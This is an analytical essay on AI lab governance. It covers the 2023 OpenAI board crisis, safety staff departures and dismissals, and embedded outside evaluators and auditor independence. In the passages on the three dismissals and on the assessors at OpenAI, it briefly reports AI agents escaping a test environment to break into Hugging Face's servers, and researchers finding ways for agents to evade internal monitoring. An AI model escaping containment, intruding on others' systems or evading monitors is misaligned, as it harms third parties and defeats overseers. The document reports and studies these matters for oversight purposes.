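On one view, staff defeated a legitimate safety check. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it because they believed he was keeping them from supervising the company. Within five days, employees and investors had reversed the decision and forced out three of the four directors who made it. Microsoft, which had no board seat, then influenced the choice of their successors. WIRED reports that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, though Nadella described their input as suggestions.

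The opposing view is that staff corrected a bad decision. Sutskever gathered evidence for about a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but much of it came from one colleague. He did not recall any director discussing whether to interview the other people involved. He later said that the process was rushed and that the board was inexperienced and had received poor legal advice. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of what Altman had concealed. Taylor, who became the board's chair, said that Altman had been "forthright" with him and the other directors.

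Official reviews have not settled whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, and Altman regained his board seat at the same time. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that case was about OpenAI's shift towards profit rather than the directors' decision.

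The evidence that the board handled the firing badly is stronger than the evidence that its reasons were wrong. Toner, Sutskever and Murati have all testified that Altman was dishonest with colleagues or directors. Their accounts are not independent, however, because Sutskever relied on Murati and the board relied on both. Taylor's praise of Altman is from a later period, when Altman knew that directors had fired him after they stopped trusting him.

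Staff had good grounds to demand the evidence, but weaker grounds to demand that every director resign before anyone had examined it. *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership* (Abrams and Williams, 2023) reported that Shear had already promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. But waiting a month would have harmed the company, because competitors were recruiting its researchers, customers were looking for other suppliers, and the share sale might have collapsed.

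The directors also had a difficult choice. A board whose duty is to a mission can in principle let its company fail, and Toner's remark to the executives reflected that view. Microsoft's offer made this a much weaker option, because if the directors had held out, many of the researchers might have continued the same work under Altman at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no authority over them.

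## Group departures and staff dissent at AI labs, 2020 to 2026

A smaller group left OpenAI together nearly three years before the company's staff threatened to do the same. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic.

### The team that left to found Anthropic

Amodei and some of the others had worked together on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is very unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagree with it should leave with others they trust and pursue their own. In Hirschman's terms, he was recommending exit over voice. The bonds among those who left OpenAI have lasted. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* names Amodei and four other co-founders among the Anthropic staff who signed a petition in July 2026.

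With the departure, OpenAI lost senior people who might have objected to later decisions from inside. They would have been only a handful of its roughly 770 employees in November 2023, though Murati's signature on the staff letter suggests that a few senior people can have a lot of influence. They might also have stayed and changed nothing, whereas at Anthropic they could write their own safety rules.

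Anthropic also gave safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI another frontier lab to join if they disagreed with management. This made a threat to leave more credible, but it made leaving easier than arguing. Anthropic also competed with OpenAI, and several people who later resigned over safety blamed competition for the risks that worried them.

### Losing two leaders in one day

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team had about 20 members. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 and that Leike posted "I resigned" the same day. Within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

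Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point", according to Fortune (2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

A second leader is less of a backup for a team if the two are likely to leave together. Two leaders who each have a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year would both leave in 4 percent of years if they decided independently, but in 20 percent if they always left together. Close colleagues who share a complaint are probably nearer to the second case.

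Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so the team depended partly on a man who had fallen out with the chief executive. Outsiders were already describing safety staff by their personal ties. In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo) identified one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the safety team, as Sutskever's ally. A safety dispute is harder to settle on its merits if executives also see it as one between two leaders' followers.

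A safety team is more likely to survive its leader's departure if other people need its approval. Suppose a company promises the team a share of its computing power, but the team's leader has to ask for it every month. If she leaves, her successor may not have enough influence to get it. If the company's rules instead forbid a launch until the team has finished its tests, the managers who want to launch have a reason to make sure it has a leader and enough computing power.

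Two weeks after the resignations, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of its board. Altman, whose leadership Leike had just criticized, was a member until that September. But the committee's place in the company's structure did not depend on one researcher, and it still existed in October 2026.

Other safety staff continued to leave OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that summer that about half of the staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had left, and that they were giving up individually rather than acting together. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about those dangers. Kokotajlo was a critic by then and was partly guessing at other people's reasons. If he was right, OpenAI lost much the same people as it would have in a group departure, but without a single event that would have forced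 the board to respond.

OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left when the company put safety and research under one leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

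A reasonable argument for merging the teams is that safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it earlier. But one manager then answers for both the launch date and the tests that might delay it. Directors could better judge the change by asking which tests each group now runs and whether any has ever delayed a launch, rather than by counting safety teams.

### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

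Colleagues and the board learn more from a departure if the person leaving can explain it. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, giving up equity he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

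Altman said he had not known about the equity provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. But a threat to take shares can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

Hirschman treated exit and voice as alternatives, and these agreements let OpenAI discourage people from using their voice even after they had left. They also kept information from the staff who remained. If five safety researchers left because of the same worry and none could say so, a sixth who shared it might think she was alone. In Granovetter's model, she could be willing to act once five others had, but she might do nothing because she didn't know why they had left.

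In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", an order that gives overseers the first chance to act.

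All four of the letter's signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Seven months earlier, 747 employees had signed a letter demanding Altman's return, most of them by name. Four people are too few to support a general conclusion, and the two groups were asking for different things. Still, the contrast fits the idea that employees feel safer defying a board on behalf of a popular chief executive than criticizing the company he runs.

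### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (Axios, 2026). He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Coxon's main written claim was that people building AI, including his colleagues, sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people said so more plainly in private than in public. He did not accuse Anthropic of hiding anything. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the race would eventually force it to cut corners.

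A newcomer's account of private conversations is hard to check, so it matters that his colleagues supported it. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader, added that more senior employees were generally more worried. Both men still worked at Anthropic when they made these statements, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces.

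*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes Joe Benton among the Anthropic researchers who supported Coxon. But Benton, who was about to join METR, had left Anthropic two weeks earlier, as he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

The soldiers of 2 Commando had protected one another by keeping quiet, whereas Hubinger and Marks supported a colleague by confirming what he had said. However, they confirmed a general fear that Anthropic's executives had also expressed in public, and Hubinger added that he believed the company was "trying its best". Their example is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's staff would confirm a specific, embarrassing fact, such as a failed test that managers had left out of a report.

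Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's 2024 post drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, because much of the public had turned against data centers by September 2026. He also says people may take a claim more seriously just because many others repeat it. A regulator who ranked warnings by publicity would have placed Coxon's far above Leike's, although Leike had run the team he was describing and had a more specific complaint.

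### A petition that executives signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and more than 1,300 by September.

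Most employees who signed the petition were publicly agreeing with their bosses. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. They argued that no company could safely slow down alone, so governments needed a way to make all of them do it together.

The wording also appealed to people with different views, so the signatures can't be used to estimate how many employees wanted to slow down immediately. Zvi, who supported the petition, praised it for separating preparation from action and for not spelling out how bad the dangers might be. Nate Soares, a researcher who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity, complained that it was "softpedaling".

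Zvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for each company's name and took staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough because LinkedIn profiles are unreliable employment records and people continued to sign after the count. They are far below the 97 percent of OpenAI's staff who signed the 2023 letter. That letter had a deadline and affected everyone's job and equity. Many employees may not have heard of the petition before it appeared, and Zvi also thinks its organizers focused on senior people.

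### Why scarce researchers have leverage

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives and influence company policy. Labs depend on these researchers to improve their models, and very few people can do the work. In 2025, competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Executives might listen to dissenting researchers because losing them could be expensive. Suppose that one researcher's departure would delay a model by two weeks, and that the model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 5 percent. That revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, so the delay would cost about $77 million. If a company decision created a 10 percent chance that the researcher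 would leave, the expected cost would be $7.7 million. For four such researchers, it would be about $31 million. They would not have to threaten to leave, because executives could estimate this cost themselves.

The clearest example in Curi's article may be that of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticized. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

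The researchers' influence is uncertain. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed internal debate but told Axios that the company's policy positions came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources also said executives were adapting to a public backlash and safety incidents. Brockman might have changed his mind for those reasons, and employees who had campaigned for a decision have a reason to take credit for it.

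The leverage may not last, either. According to the petition, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, they will need fewer of the researchers who now have the most influence over them. Researchers who want lasting limits on their companies would therefore do better to use their influence now to strengthen boards, audits and laws than to rely on threatening to resign later.

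### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate independently.

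OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it also described a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not publish the evidence or describe the violations in detail.

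The three replied on 8 October in separate posts and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to the press and wrote that they did not believe they had ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Own account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR |
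| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email; she says she had it for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |
| Balesni | Sought commitments across companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor | OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" |

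Balesni's statement appears in a Fortune commentary by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch, advocates who help AI whistleblowers speak out and who used the case to argue against letting AI companies police themselves. The quotation may still be accurate, but it is Balesni's recollection of what the company told him, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company's public explanation did not link the dismissals to METR.

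Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". OpenAI wrote that the policies were clear. An employee could therefore have followed the usual practice and still broken a written rule. The Safety and Security Committee could check whether the rules predated the messages and whether OpenAI had punished employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons.

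The three employees OpenAI fired had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before their dismissal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). This is weak evidence of retaliation, because hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition and OpenAI had endorsed it. Korbak's work with METR and Balesni's work with people at other companies distinguished them more clearly from their colleagues.

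Aschenbrenner had given a similar account of his own dismissal in 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document about safety with outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. A company that may hold dangerous models has to control its information and can't let each employee decide what is safe to send to friends elsewhere. But if its rules are vague, the people who talk most to outside evaluators take the largest risk.

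Safety researchers also have ties across organizations. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which is an outside evaluator. Korbak had worked on Anthropic's models, and Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. These relationships probably help evaluators learn what is happening inside a lab. They could also make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a friend, or lead a lab to suspect that its staff are more loyal to other safety researchers than to the company.

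The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify limiting METR's access, and wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Their letter ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that employees had posted in support of Altman in 2023. Unlike those employees, the researchers were at odds with the chief executive and had no blanket job offer from Microsoft.

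### Whether to stay or leave

On the day the researchers published their letter, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded staff to quit. Bengio (2026) argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety work inside the labs does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and kept their heads down. He was also recruiting, since he wanted departing staff to join groups such as LawZero, his own nonprofit.

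He acknowledged reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. Benton, describing the dilemma from the inside, said people he knew feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is less sympathetic and argues that people who join a lab to do only safety research misunderstand the lab's incentives.

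Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railway, which lost its most demanding customers, is a reason against following Bengio's advice to leave. If four people on a team would object to a dangerous launch, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 59 percent. If one of them leaves, it falls to 49 percent. On a team with only one such person, her departure lowers the chance from 20 percent to zero. As more of these people leave, each departure reduces the chance of a report by more than the one before.

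But leaving can accomplish things that staying cannot. News of Coxon's resignation reached senators within two days. Losing the people who run safety tests would also delay a lab's next model if executives, customers or regulators insist on those tests. Otherwise, the lab could release the model on schedule with weaker tests. The case for leaving is therefore stronger where release really depends on safety work, which is also where staying gives a researcher the most influence.

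Benton chose a third option by moving to METR, where he still has a way to influence the company he left and can also examine other labs. But an evaluator has a limited number of jobs, and it still needs people inside the companies who will answer its questions honestly. Coxon had chosen exit, but he called for voice rather than simply telling researchers to resign. Fortune (2026) reported that he asked whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

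Researchers could also make a conditional promise, for instance to resign together if their company releases a model that has failed an agreed test. They could keep raising concerns inside the company until they needed to leave, and their threat would be more credible than one person's. But someone independent would have to decide whether the model had failed, because otherwise the group would be judging whether its own condition had been met.

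### Serving oversight or replacing it

Staff pressure serves oversight when it gives a legitimate overseer more information or more power to decide. Three groups applied this kind of pressure and left the final decision to someone else. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted a protected way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. The dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's committees and asked the company to keep its promises to outside evaluators. The petition's signatories asked a government for tools it did not have.

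The military disputes of 2026 are harder to classify. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By acting together, employees of rival companies made it harder for the government to play one company against another. Supporters can argue that a private company is free to turn down a contract, while critics can argue that an elected government, not a group of engineers, should decide how to defend the country.

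Researchers' influence comes closest to replacing oversight when they can block an agreement by threatening to leave. Curi writes that any deal the companies strike, even with a government, will also have to satisfy their top scientists. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Neither the scientists nor the executives are elected, but executives answer to a board, and no board can easily overrule scientists whom rivals are waiting to hire.

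So far, the bills that OpenAI's researchers say they pushed for would strengthen outside oversight. But staff can also use their leverage to resist oversight. OpenAI's staff used it to overrule the board in 2023, and researchers who favor audits today might use it against an auditor who recommended halting their work.

Pressure for caution can also leave overseers with less to examine. In *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing their most powerful models and use them only internally. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. But outside researchers cannot test an internal model unless the company lets them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

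Almost all of this evidence comes from people who spoke publicly or to reporters, and many of them work on safety. Other teams may have said nothing because they agree with their executives, are afraid, or have norms that discourage speaking up. If OpenAI's 350 petition signatories had been spread at random across teams of ten, about 71 percent of those teams would have had no signatory. The real proportion was probably higher, since people who work together tend to sign together. A director could not tell from the list of names whether a team with no signatories was content or was hiding a failed test.

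## Outside evaluators, internal audit and protected reporting

Directors who suspect that a team has hidden a failed test can investigate without a confession by bringing in an outsider to work alongside the team or having an auditor compare the team's reports with its logs. They can also make it safer for members to talk. How much the directors learn depends on who appoints and pays the overseer, who can end the overseer's work, what the overseer can see and who hears the result.

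### METR's team at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

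METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's first results under close access came three weeks later. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

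METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, a much broader right than the one it described in its October announcement. The work began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

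Because METR had access to both the public and private versions of an Anthropic document, it could see a gap between them without any employee having to inform on a colleague. In the public version, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

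A deliberately hidden test would be harder to find. Anthropic had roughly 5,500 staff on LinkedIn in the summer of 2026. If ten of them knew about such a test and METR picked its fifteen interviewees at random, it would have about a 3 percent chance of speaking to any of them. METR does not choose people at random, and its access to internal data probably matters more than its interviews. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

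In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) says it is not. METR has no authority at Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research center that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. This is a fair objection to relying on METR alone, but it doesn't make METR's findings wrong, and a captive evaluator would not have written METR's November report.

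### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Sam Altman had promised in September to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

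Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models and their written reasoning, selected safety tests, and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

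OpenAI can ask for redactions of nonpublic information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings, so directors don't have to rely on executives to pass them on. This matters most for internal models, because outside customers won't notice problems with them. Transluce must first take disagreements to its contact at OpenAI, but it can raise them with the committee if the usual steps don't settle them.

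Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of a public report. But to get confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and in a small team that may be enough to identify who said it. An engineer who knew this would do better to point Apollo to a log file than to describe its contents. She might also be wary of talking because OpenAI had just dismissed METR's technical contact.

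Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo has already used that right. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this might leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

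Of the other two assessors, METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which may be useful to the researchers but gives a board little independent information.

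There is some evidence that visits like these find real gaps. Earlier in 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when their tests began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models. The lack of monitoring was probably an oversight rather than a secret, so finding it is only weak evidence that the researchers could have uncovered something a team was determined to hide.

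Companies also want time before a finding becomes public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if an assessor finished a week before a launch and had to wait 30 days to publish, the public would hear about the problem 23 days after the model came out.

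Redactions hold back the development of safety standards over time. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop these standards while relying on judgments whose basis is hidden. The science is young enough that two competent evaluators could interpret the same data differently, and readers of a redacted report can't tell which evaluator they would have agreed with. Letting a government agency read the full version would ease this problem, but it wouldn't help the wider research community.

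### Who chooses and pays the auditor

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Each company hires its own auditor, and how much the auditor learns will depend heavily on the contract.

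Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, to test its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that hopes for years of business from a client has a reason not to upset it.

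A field experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect what they report. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes how the researchers changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, and left it as it was for the rest. Under the new system, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone else remeasure a sample of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less.

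Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot separate the effect of pooled payment from that of the checks. Smokestack emissions are also easier to measure twice than the risk from an AI model. Still, labs could copy most of the design by paying into a common fund, letting a third party assign evaluators, and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests.

### Examiners who work inside banks

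Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, justified embedded evaluators by pointing out that government examiners have desks inside the largest banks. The table compares the examiners' position with that of three overseers of AI companies.

| Overseer | Who appoints and pays | Who can end the work | What the overseer sees | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites METR but does not pay it | Anthropic or METR | Internal tools, data and staff | The public, with redactions |
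| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the staff but does not pay them | The pilot ends after six weeks | Selected models, tests and transcripts | The public, with redactions, and a board committee in full |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Access meant to resemble an employee's | Not yet settled |
| Resident bank examiner | A government agency | The agency | The bank's systems and staff | The agency, which can issue orders |

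The biggest difference is in the last column. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and law school dean, told CNBC that examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers, while an AI evaluator can only investigate and report. She said that if a company picks its evaluators, limits what they see and can ignore them, the result looks much like an internal compliance department. Her comments appear in a Chinese account of the CNBC report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Albert Ziegler, who leads model testing at the security company XBOW, said in the same report that evaluators have no veto but can force a company to make an informed decision.

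Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Bank examiners, however, had legal power and still grew too close to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much.

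Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were slow to press their concerns, because they needed information from bank staff and did not want to spoil the relationship. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim also found that the New York Fed valued consensus so highly that findings were weakened as they passed through layers of colleagues, and that people were afraid to speak up. This norm within their own group hindered the examiners as much as their friendship with the bankers did.

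After the financial crisis, the New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined the team examining Goldman Sachs in October 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firmwide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In the recordings, supervisors discuss how to raise a concern without seeming hostile to the bank.

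The New York Fed denied firing Segarra for her finding. A federal judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 without deciding who was right, largely because the Fed guidance she relied on did not count as a law or regulation. The recordings are good evidence of the culture Beim described, but they come from one team and can't establish why she lost her job.

An evaluator inside a lab could suffer from both problems Beim found. Boards tend to ask whether the evaluator is independent of the lab, and less often whether a junior evaluator can disagree with her own team. According to Brinsa, METR attributed its main estimate at Anthropic to most of the staff who worked on the assessment, a modest step that lets readers know the team was not unanimous.

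### Moving overseers before they get too close

A common remedy is to limit how long overseers stay in one place. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at every nuclear power plant and has long limited them to seven years at a site. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years.

The best evidence for rotation comes from factories. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied almost 17,000 inspections of suppliers' working conditions in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Inspectors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had inspected the same factory before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the inspection, which agrees with the Gujarat experiment.

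Under a rotation set by rule, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many US banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used this rotation to compare the two and found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. This shows that a second overseer with a different employer can judge the same institution noticeably more harshly. It does not show that familiarity makes examiners lenient, because the two agencies have different incentives.

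Rotation also loses the knowledge an audit firm has built up about its client. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, with no increase when the relationship was long. In a 2003 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, about four in five large audit firms and large companies said that a new audit firm was more likely to miss a problem in its early years. Both groups had reasons to dislike rotation, but Carcello and Nagy's result is consistent with what they said.

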